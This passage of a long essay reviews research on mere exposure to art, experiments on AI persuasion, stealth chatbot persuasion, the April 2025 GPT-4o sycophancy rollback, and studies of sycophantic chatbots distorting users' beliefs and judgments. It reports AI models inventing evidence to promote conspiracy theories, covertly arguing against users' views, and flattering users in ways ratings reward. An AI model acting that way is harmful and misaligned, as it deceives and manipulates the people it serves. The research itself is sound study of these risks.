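The psychologist James Cutting (2003) tested the idea on French Impressionism, using 66 pairs of pictures, each pair by the same artist, from about the same date and with a similar subject. To estimate how often people had come across each picture, he and an assistant looked through perhaps 6,000 books in Cornell University's libraries and counted 4,232 reproductions. When 166 students were asked which picture in each pair they liked best, they chose the more often reproduced one 59% of the time, although they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures.

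Books may reproduce some pictures more often because they are better, and students may be able to see that they are. Cutting didn't believe this "for a moment". Children aged six to nine, who had seen much less art, chose the more reproduced picture only 51% of the time. That counts somewhat against this explanation, but the children seemed to go by bright colours and may not have judged the same qualities as adults.

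His stronger evidence comes from a classroom study. Over 21 lectures, he showed a different class the less reproduced picture of each pair four times and the more reproduced one once, for about two seconds each time and without comment. Afterwards, 116 students chose the more reproduced picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same 51 pairs in the earlier class. Nine points is a large shift for about eight seconds of viewing. However, the earlier class was from two years before, and a random half of the same class would have been a better comparison group.

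All of these pictures were by admired painters. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) tested whether exposure would also make people like bad pictures more. They used landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". More than 100 students took part, according to the University of Leeds press release *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*. One group saw some of the pictures once and others four or five times during classes, while a control group saw none of them. Both groups then rated every picture.

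Exposure made students like Kinkade's paintings less. The press release says that it made them like Millais's more, but the researchers' own summary, *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013), says only that liking for Millais didn't fall. The researchers suggest, as a rough test, that a work is probably bad if people like it less the more they see it. Such a test would be valuable because a company couldn't make bad work pass it just by showing the work more often.

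According to the same summary, the researchers considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as another example of bad art in follow-up experiments, but dropped him because his pictures grew on them. By their own test, this meant he wasn't bad. But if researchers remove every supposedly bad painter whose work improves on repeated viewing, the theory can't fail. They could avoid this by asking other people to list bad painters in advance and keeping everyone on the list.

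In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, a later reply to a philosopher who had cited the Kinkade result, Cutting objects that one bad painter can't represent all bad art. A proper test needs at least two bad painters and two good ones, all from the same period, so that differences in style aren't mistaken for differences in quality. Cutting is right, because Millais and Kinkade worked a century apart, and students could have tired of something in Kinkade's style that has little to do with how good he is.

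Still, Cutting readily accepted that exposure might work differently on bad art. He said he had left quality out of his theory because he didn't know how to measure it, and that he had never denied its importance. The two results are reasonably compatible. Cutting matched his pictures so closely that a little familiarity could change which one people preferred. More exposure to a picture people dislike might only give them more time to notice why they dislike it.

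The classroom method would also work for AI-made pictures and poems. An experimenter could show a random half of a class the same AI-made pictures every week, show the other half comparable pictures by people, and have everyone rate both sets at the end of term. The comparison would be weaker if both halves also saw many AI-made pictures outside class.

### The taste that people return to

In the music experiments, false information changed what people tried, but their own taste partly limited the effect. With time and open access, their choices drifted back toward what they would have chosen alone. The researchers could see this only because they had a comparison group that had never seen the counts.

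But that group had already heard years of radio. Earlier influence had helped produce the taste that the worlds drifted back to, which is q in the formula above. Suppose a chatbot spent five years praising the qualities that A happens to have, until 60% of people would choose A by themselves. A's share would then settle at 60%. A researcher who measured q only at the end would find that choices matched independent taste exactly, and would report that the crowd had corrected itself. To detect the chatbot's influence, the researcher would need an earlier measurement of q or some people the chatbot hadn't reached, who are often hard to find outside the laboratory.

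The experiments were also short. The two runs of the 2006 Music Lab study lasted 69 and 83 days, and the typical participant listened to one song. Cutting's students saw each picture for a few seconds over one term. His count of reproductions in books covers a century of exposure, but it can't separate the effect of repetition from the reasons publishers chose those pictures.

Values probably recover from manipulation less easily than taste does. A teenager who downloads an unpopular song loses nothing, but someone who breaks a social norm may lose friends. Van de Rijt limits his argument to cases where nobody punishes people for being different and where an option doesn't become more valuable when others choose it. Most social norms fail at least one of these conditions.

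His mechanism also works only if dissent is visible, because each person who chooses B has to change the count that the next person sees. This could not happen among the men in Riyadh, who saw too little of each other's support for women working.

A listener gets new evidence about whether she likes a song each time she plays it. Experience tests some values in a similar way. A resident who has been talked out of caring about quiet may find that the noise keeps her awake once the flats are full. But if she has been talked out of feeling any duty to newcomers, it is hard to think of an experience that would reliably bring the feeling back.

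## Experiments on AI persuasion

Experiments on AI persuasion use a comparison group, as the music experiments did, but here that group usually talks to a chatbot too, on an unrelated topic. These trials are a good way to test whether the chatbot changed people's views, and they can also test whether its claims were accurate when someone can fact-check them. They don't show whether a change of view was an improvement.

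### How a trial works

In a persuasion trial, participants first rate how much they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign each participant to talk with an AI that argues for the statement or to join a control group, which has a conversation about a neutral topic. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. The effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, adjusted for any difference in their initial ratings.

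Suppose in the housing town, residents who discuss the flats with the chatbot go from an average of 48 to 62, while residents who discuss gardening with it go from 48 to 50. The effect is 12 points rather than 14, because the second group rose by 2 without hearing the chatbot's arguments about the flats. Perhaps they read the local news that week, or thought harder about the flats after the first survey. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was more open-minded than the other.

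Researchers usually report effects in points on the scale, or as the change in the percentage of people who say yes. To compare trials that use different scales, they divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings are spread. If the standard deviation in the town is 30 points, an effect of 12 points is 0.4 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the control group to a rating higher than about two-thirds of the group. These measures can give quite different impressions, because a small average shift can turn many noes into yeses if many people start just below the midpoint.

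### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four trials covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The first three trials were about ten UK policy proposals, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

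The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since most of the groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue for, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. Another group, the "selected laypeople", had done best among 1,154 members of the public in a four-round persuasion tournament.

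| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI shifted participants' views by about 13 points on average. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two trials had an estimated effect as large as AI's. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders.

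AI's main advantage seems to be the amount of information it can provide. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, with both human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. Counting only accurate claims, the figure was 75%.

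The number of claims probably doesn't fully explain the results. After coaching, the debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims but was only as persuasive as the debaters. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims or answered objections better.

AI clearly changed people's views, but the trials provide much less evidence about whether the new views were accurate. Participants were very bad at telling when a persuader was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A developer would therefore learn almost nothing about a conversation's accuracy by asking users how informative it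 was.

The fourth trial measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. They first talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and Claude increased them by 21.3 pence. A company could easily improve a fundraising AI by trial and error, because it can see how much each person gives after the conversation. But that amount measures only how persuasive the AI was, and it would have gone up just the same if the AI had talked people into giving to a badly run charity.

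Most of the effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the first three trials for their views again, and 2,782 replied. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation trial received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave. This is useful evidence on the shift question because it means one conversation changes most people's views only temporarily. It doesn't show that the old views were better, since people may have forgotten good arguments as easily as bad ones.

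### Conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are easier to fact-check than policies. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75, then instructed an AI to argue for or against the theory, chosen at random. In most versions, they allowed the AI to invent evidence. They didn't include a control conversation because, in earlier trials, people who talked about something else hardly changed their beliefs.

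An automated fact-check in the first three experiments rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so participants who came to believe their theory more strongly had usually become less accurate. Here, unlike in most cases, knowing whether beliefs became more accurate nearly settles whether the influence was good, because someone who wonders whether the moon landing was faked presumably wants to know the truth.

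| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Change in belief when told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The AI was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, unless the researchers told it to be accurate. Debunking did produce more very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion. In the second experiment, one participant gave a 49% chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, then raised it to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

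In the first two experiments, participants rated the AI more favorably when it promoted their theory than when it debunked it. In the first, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it told them more that was new to them (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative, and no more biased. (One sentence about all four experiments combined gives the higher ratings to debunking, but this contradicts the paper's abstract and is probably a slip.) Costello and colleagues suggest that people liked having their suspicions confirmed. A company that trained a chatbot on ratings like these would be rewarding it for misleading people.

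People's trust in AI also rose more after the AI promoted a claim than after it debunked one, and people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. One misleading conversation might therefore make the next one more persuasive, though nobody tested this.

The false beliefs were easy to correct. After each conversation in which the AI had promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it might have lied, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant whose belief about chemicals from aircraft had reached 99% ended at 10%. In the fourth experiment, participants whose AI had debunked their theory also had a corrective conversation and kept their new doubts, which suggests that a second conversation doesn't simply reverse the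 first. The conditions were very favourable, though. The correction came immediately, from a model that had read the whole transcript, and most people who are misled by a chatbot never receive a correction.

A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promotion by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. The share of the promoting AI's claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%. In 15% of conversations the AI didn't promote the theory at all, and often argued against it after setting out the facts. GPT-5.2 behaved like this without the instruction, and when the researchers told it to promote a theory, belief in it fell by 14 points.

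But even with the instruction, promotion raised belief by almost 5 points, because an AI can mislead people with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explains them. False claims may not add much to the effect. Among the three newer models that did promote theories, Gemini had the highest share of false claims (89%) and the smallest effect, while Claude had the lowest share (41%) and the largest effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern. Still, a developer who checks each claim separately could give a perfect score to a conversation that left the user more wrong. To detect this, the developer would have to check what the user believes at the end.

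The fact-checker in these experiments was an AI model with access to the web. Its verdicts tend to agree with those of professional fact-checkers, but it could share some mistakes with the models it checks. Shared mistakes probably matter little for claims about chemicals from aircraft and more for questions on which most models lean the same way.

Costello and colleagues also asked participants in the fourth experiment to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points, while promotion had little effect on what people would post. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. The posts were an exercise, though, and nobody published them.

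### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Participants in all these trials agreed to spend several minutes discussing one topic with an AI meant to change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. The experiment gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly divided them into three groups. The first group's chatbot secretly argued against each participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, but the third group also had a single conversation at the end in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

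Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. This is equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The true stealth effect may be zero, because if the three groups were about the same size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations between two of them, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's earlier views.

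*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it, since a message can't persuade someone who never receives it. Most trials ensure that participants receive the message and measure whether they accept it. Kalla's result would fit equally well if hidden arguments worked as well as open ones but reached only about one participant in ten, or if they reached everyone but worked a tenth as well. In the first case, a company could get a much larger effect by steering conversations toward the policy more often.

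Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for one policy that most people rarely discuss. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that people who volunteer for trials may hold their views less firmly than others, and finds no sign of AI persuasion in the 2026 midterm elections.

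A one-point effect could still decide a close vote if a popular chatbot pushed all its users the same way. In Kalla's experiment, the chatbot instead pushed supporters of the policy one way and opponents the other. Even if this had worked well, a poll of the whole group might have found no average change, because the two shifts would have cancelled out. To look for an effect, Kalla had to know each person's starting view and which way the chatbot had argued.

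Hidden persuasion is much more likely to work when the user has already brought up the topic. Someone who asks a chatbot for a book, for example, will almost certainly see what it recommends. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot, without being told that the experiment promoted a fifth of the products. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the results as evidence that AI can persuade people to make purchases.

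### Writing assistants

People who write with an AI assistant choose the topic themselves, but the assistant can influence almost every sentence. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in the posts, which 500 independent judges assessed, and shifted the writers' own opinions in a survey afterwards.

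Many of the writers didn't notice. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people take up ideas from AI while writing, describes this kind of shift as often happening without the user's awareness. This may be because people who accept a suggested sentence and build on it come to see the argument as their own. Asking users whether an assistant has influenced them is therefore a poor way to answer the shift question. Jakesch and colleagues could answer it by comparing writers whose assistants favored different views. They had no similar way to answer the accuracy question, because "social media is good for society" combines many factual claims with a judgment about what makes a society good.

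Assistants can also change what readers think the writer believes. For *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without help from one of three leading models. In the main study they collected about 2.9 million ratings of 10,008 paragraphs. They used the data to train models to distort writers' positions less. Researchers have a fairly good independent standard for measuring this kind of distortion, because they can ask the writer what she thinks and compare her answer with readers' impressions. But the standard is independent only if the assistant hasn't already changed the writer's opinion, as it did in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, so researchers would need to ask her before she starts writing.

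Distorted impressions could greatly affect social norms. The men in Riyadh misjudged their neighbours' views because they rarely heard them. If everyone's posts passed through the same few assistants, people might misjudge their neighbours' views despite hearing them constantly.

### Arguing back

People who disagree with a friend usually say so, and may find out that one of them is wrong. They seem to do this less with AI. In studies described in *From People to Prompts* (2026), Tomaino had participants discuss a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. He told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more open to its position.

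In pilot studies, participants said AI was harder to persuade than a person. Many thought it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance, so they presumably saw little point in arguing. Because Tomaino assigned the labels at random, the experiment shows that believing their partner is an AI makes people easier to persuade. It is less clear that this happens because they argue less, since some people may have stopped arguing because they already agreed.

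Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants what they were talking to, so their trials may underestimate how persuasive AI is when people know they are talking to one. A label that says "AI" might therefore make it more persuasive, contrary to what the label's designers intend. An explicit warning seems to work better, at least against political persuasion, as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found.

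If users argue less with an AI than they would with a person, a transcript without objections gives companies weak evidence that users agreed with the AI, and even weaker evidence that the AI was right.

### A $15 minimum wage

One trial in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* was about raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Some participants talked with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, some watched a video of a person giving their position, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The researchers asked all participants for their views immediately afterwards.

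The comparison with the control group shows whether the AI shifted people's views. Accuracy is also easy to check in some cases, since anyone can look up whether the minimum wage is $7.25. It is harder to check whether a $15 minimum wage would eliminate many jobs. Economists can compare places that raised their minimum wage with similar places that didn't, but this may take years and the results may be disputed.

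Suppose economists eventually agree that of every twenty workers affected, nineteen would get a raise and one would lose her job. Maria starts the trial with a rating of 40 because she thinks one in five would lose their jobs. The chatbot corrects her, and her rating rises to 70. Tom also starts at 40. He already knows the right figure but thinks that raises for nineteen people don't justify putting one out of work. The chatbot persuades him to mind the job loss less, and his rating also rises to 70.

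The trial records the same 30-point change for Maria and Tom. Maria's change was an improvement by the standards she started with, because she had always cared about jobs and was wrong about how many were at risk. Tom's was a loss by his old priorities but an improvement by his new ones. Learning more about employment wouldn't settle which priorities to use, and a bigger trial would only measure the 30-point change more precisely.

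Researchers could at least tell Maria and Tom apart by asking separately how many jobs people expect the policy to eliminate and how many job losses they would accept. None of the attitude ratings in these trials separates the two. Researchers could also show Tom's reasons to people in the control group, whose priorities the chatbot hasn't changed. If most of them thought he had become callous, that would be good evidence that the chatbot had moved him away from what people like him usually value, but it wouldn't show whether they were right to value it.

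## User approval as a check on deployed chatbots

Persuasion trials have a control group, but a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users mostly has their ratings. The company learns every day which replies people liked and uses this to decide how the next version should behave. This outcome feedback is fast and cheap, but each user has just read the reply they are rating, and it may have influenced their judgment.

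### From a thumbs-up to a training signal

Users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on a reply, and companies sometimes show them two replies side by side and ask which is better. Nobody rates most replies, so developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which reply people would choose. The usual kind gives each reply a score r and sets the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B at

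1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters choose a flattering reply over a blunt one 60% of the time, the flattering reply's score must be about 0.4 higher. The 40% of choices that favored the blunt reply narrow the gap, but the flattering reply still scores higher. Developers then have the chatbot write many replies and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely.

Approval is rarely the only signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and compliance with the company's written rules. Each signal has a weight, and changing the weights can change which reply scores higher. Suppose a blunt reply scores 1.0 for quality and 0.2 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The blunt reply wins by 0.84 to 0.66 if approval has 20% of the weight and quality has the rest, but the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.60 if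 approval has 50%. The winner changes when approval has about 36% of the weight.

Before a full release, companies usually run an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one. The company then compares how the two groups rate the chatbot and how often they use it. This tests well whether users like the new version, but it doesn't show whether their approval is a good guide to the chatbot's influence, because a chatbot can raise its ratings by changing the people who rate it, as in Carroll and colleagues' model. Costello and colleagues' participants, for example, rated an AI more highly when it promoted their conspiracy theory.

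### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to it over the following year. The April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

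The new version generally looked good on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times report, reports that these users were also more likely to return to it daily. According to The Decoder, return rates had by then become OpenAI's key measure of success.

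None of the pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also has experts chat with each new model before launch, and some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says they were more worried about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder, however, reports that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone did find the model too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Either way, OpenAI released the model on the strength of its good metrics, despite some experts' unease.

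The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

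### What caught the error

The users in the A/B test liked the model, but once everyone had it, the problem was obvious within days. One explanation is that the change was sudden enough for people to compare the model with the previous version they remembered. If OpenAI had made the same change in fifty small steps over two years, it might never have stood out.

This is probably part of the answer, but the users in the A/B test had presumably used the old version too, and a side-by-side test makes comparison even easier. People who compare two versions don't always prefer the less agreeable one. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a user revolt, partly because users found its successor, GPT-5.2, cold. These users were unusual, since only about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day. The GPT-4o they used was also not the version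 OpenAI had withdrawn. Still, they could compare the two models directly, and they wanted to keep the more agreeable one. Comparing versions shows people that a chatbot has changed, but they judge the change by what they are used to.

Averages may also have hidden the problem. The blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes the New York Times as reporting that the A/B testers liked the model but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. If 60% of users like a new version slightly more and 10% find it alarming, a test that counts every thumbs-up and thumbs-down equally will show an improvement. After a release, the alarmed 10% can complain in public and post their conversations, and strangers have little reason to feel flattered by a reply praising someone else's foolish plan.

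The expert testers had noticed something before any of this. They were judging the model rather than seeking advice about their own lives, and the model couldn't influence their standard, because OpenAI had already written that its models shouldn't flatter users.

Some ordinary users also notice flattery on their own. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who stopped trusting its feedback because it would validate any position. Some lost motivation when they realised their confidence had come from flattery, while others valued the validation and thought it had helped their mental health. Flattery would be harder for users to notice if a chatbot used it more selectively.

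### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for less obvious harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

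Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland when it contains endangered species, which would distort her beliefs. It could pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment, which would distort her value judgment. Or she might believe in protecting the forest, ask the AI to draft her public comment, and submit one that doesn't reflect her position. The standard for the second and third cases is the person's own deeper values, so applying the definition doesn't require deciding whether those values are right.

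Transcripts seldom reveal what someone deeply values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured potential, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these distortions. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, after a smaller model had filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the research:

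| Potential for | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically hands moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

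About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Claude rarely invented the false beliefs. More often, users brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, Claude agreed emphatically, and they built on that. On value judgments, users nearly always asked for a verdict ("am I wrong?") and seldom argued with the answer.

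The rates are rough estimates. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe ones.

### Who gave a thumbs-up, and who regretted it

Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs-up more often than average.

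The researchers then looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. For beliefs, these included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" and actions based on the false belief, such as ending a relationship. For value judgments and actions, they included regret. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back to write "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, but users rated conversations with inauthentic value judgments or actions well below average.

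People usually expect facts to be easier to check than values, and for an outsider they are. An investigator could find out whether a user's colleagues are conspiring against him, but the user can't tell by reflecting on it, because a false belief feels just like a true one to the person who holds it. But someone who rereads a cruel message she sent her sister can compare it with how she thinks sisters should treat each other. As long as her own values are intact, she may be a better judge of this than anyone else.

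Some of the contrast comes from the method, though. Regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify inauthentic judgments and actions, and people who regret following a chatbot's advice tend to give it a thumbs-down. A user who acted against his values and felt pleased about it might have left no sign of this in the transcript.

The search for regret is therefore most likely to miss the cases where influence went deepest. Suppose a chatbot changes the values of 100 people, and 20 of them later feel that the new values aren't really theirs. The search finds those 20, and their low ratings make it look as if users reliably notice this kind of influence. The other 80 approve, as converted Bob does. In the 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no cases of distorted value judgments. They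 rightly don't treat this as evidence that there weren't any.

Another weakness of regret over actions is that it depends on how things turned out. Many of the regretted messages led to rejection, blocking or worse arguments. A user whose former partner had replied warmly might never have decided that the message wasn't really him. Regret is therefore useful feedback on the advice, but weaker evidence about whether the message fitted the user's values. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it.

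OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would probably help with messages people regret by the next morning. It would help much less with someone who still believes the conspiracy theory a year later, or whose values have changed to match the advice.

Training a chatbot directly on ratings like these would reward it for riskier conversations. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering replies among those picked stayed roughly level as the batches grew, whereas it would have risen if the preference model had favoured them. The preference model didn't have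 the strong bias that the raw ratings suggest, but it didn't discourage disempowering replies either.

### Experiments on agreeable chatbots

Sharma and colleagues couldn't know how the same users would have rated a less agreeable reply. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong. Eleven leading AI models still took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

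In the study's most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Compared with people whose chatbot disapproved, those whose chatbot endorsed their behaviour rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

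Nobody knew who had been in the wrong in these 800 conflicts, so the experiment shows that the chatbot changed people's judgment, but not that it made their judgment worse. There was also no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may come from the disapproving one making people more apologetic. Another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments partly avoids the first problem, because people imagined themselves in conflicts that Reddit users had already judged. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its advice lower, but it influenced them just as much, so low approval is not evidence that a chatbot has had little influence.

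In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked people to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers, a task with a right answer. The rule was that the numbers were even. Of those who worked with an ordinary GPT chatbot, 5.9% found it, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences that fitted the rule. The chatbot tended to supply examples that matched what the person already suspected.

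Such examples can mislead even a perfectly logical person. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 100, and a user thinks the rule is equally likely to be "multiples of ten" or "even numbers". There are 10 multiples of ten and 50 even numbers, so if examples were drawn at random from the numbers that fit the true rule, any particular multiple of ten would be five times as likely under the first rule. After three such examples, the odds would be 125 to 1 in favour of "multiples of ten", or more than 99%. But if the chatbot picks examples to fit her guess of "multiples of ten", she would see multiples of ten under either rule, and her confidence should stay at 50%. If she assumes the examples are random, she will be misled even though every one is correct.

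The best evidence on the other side is from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 Americans decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, making 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite.

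Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. In tasks with a right answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. In tasks that depended on people's own preferences, there was no accuracy to measure. People's choices became more alike in those tasks, but that doesn't show that they chose better. Their confidence rose by about the same amount in both kinds of task, so it doesn't show whether their choices improved either.

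Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version instructed to be more sycophantic, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found something similar with four versions of one model. They measured accuracy by asking the model factual questions and then repeatedly pushing it toward a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions and rated it out of five.

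| Version | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
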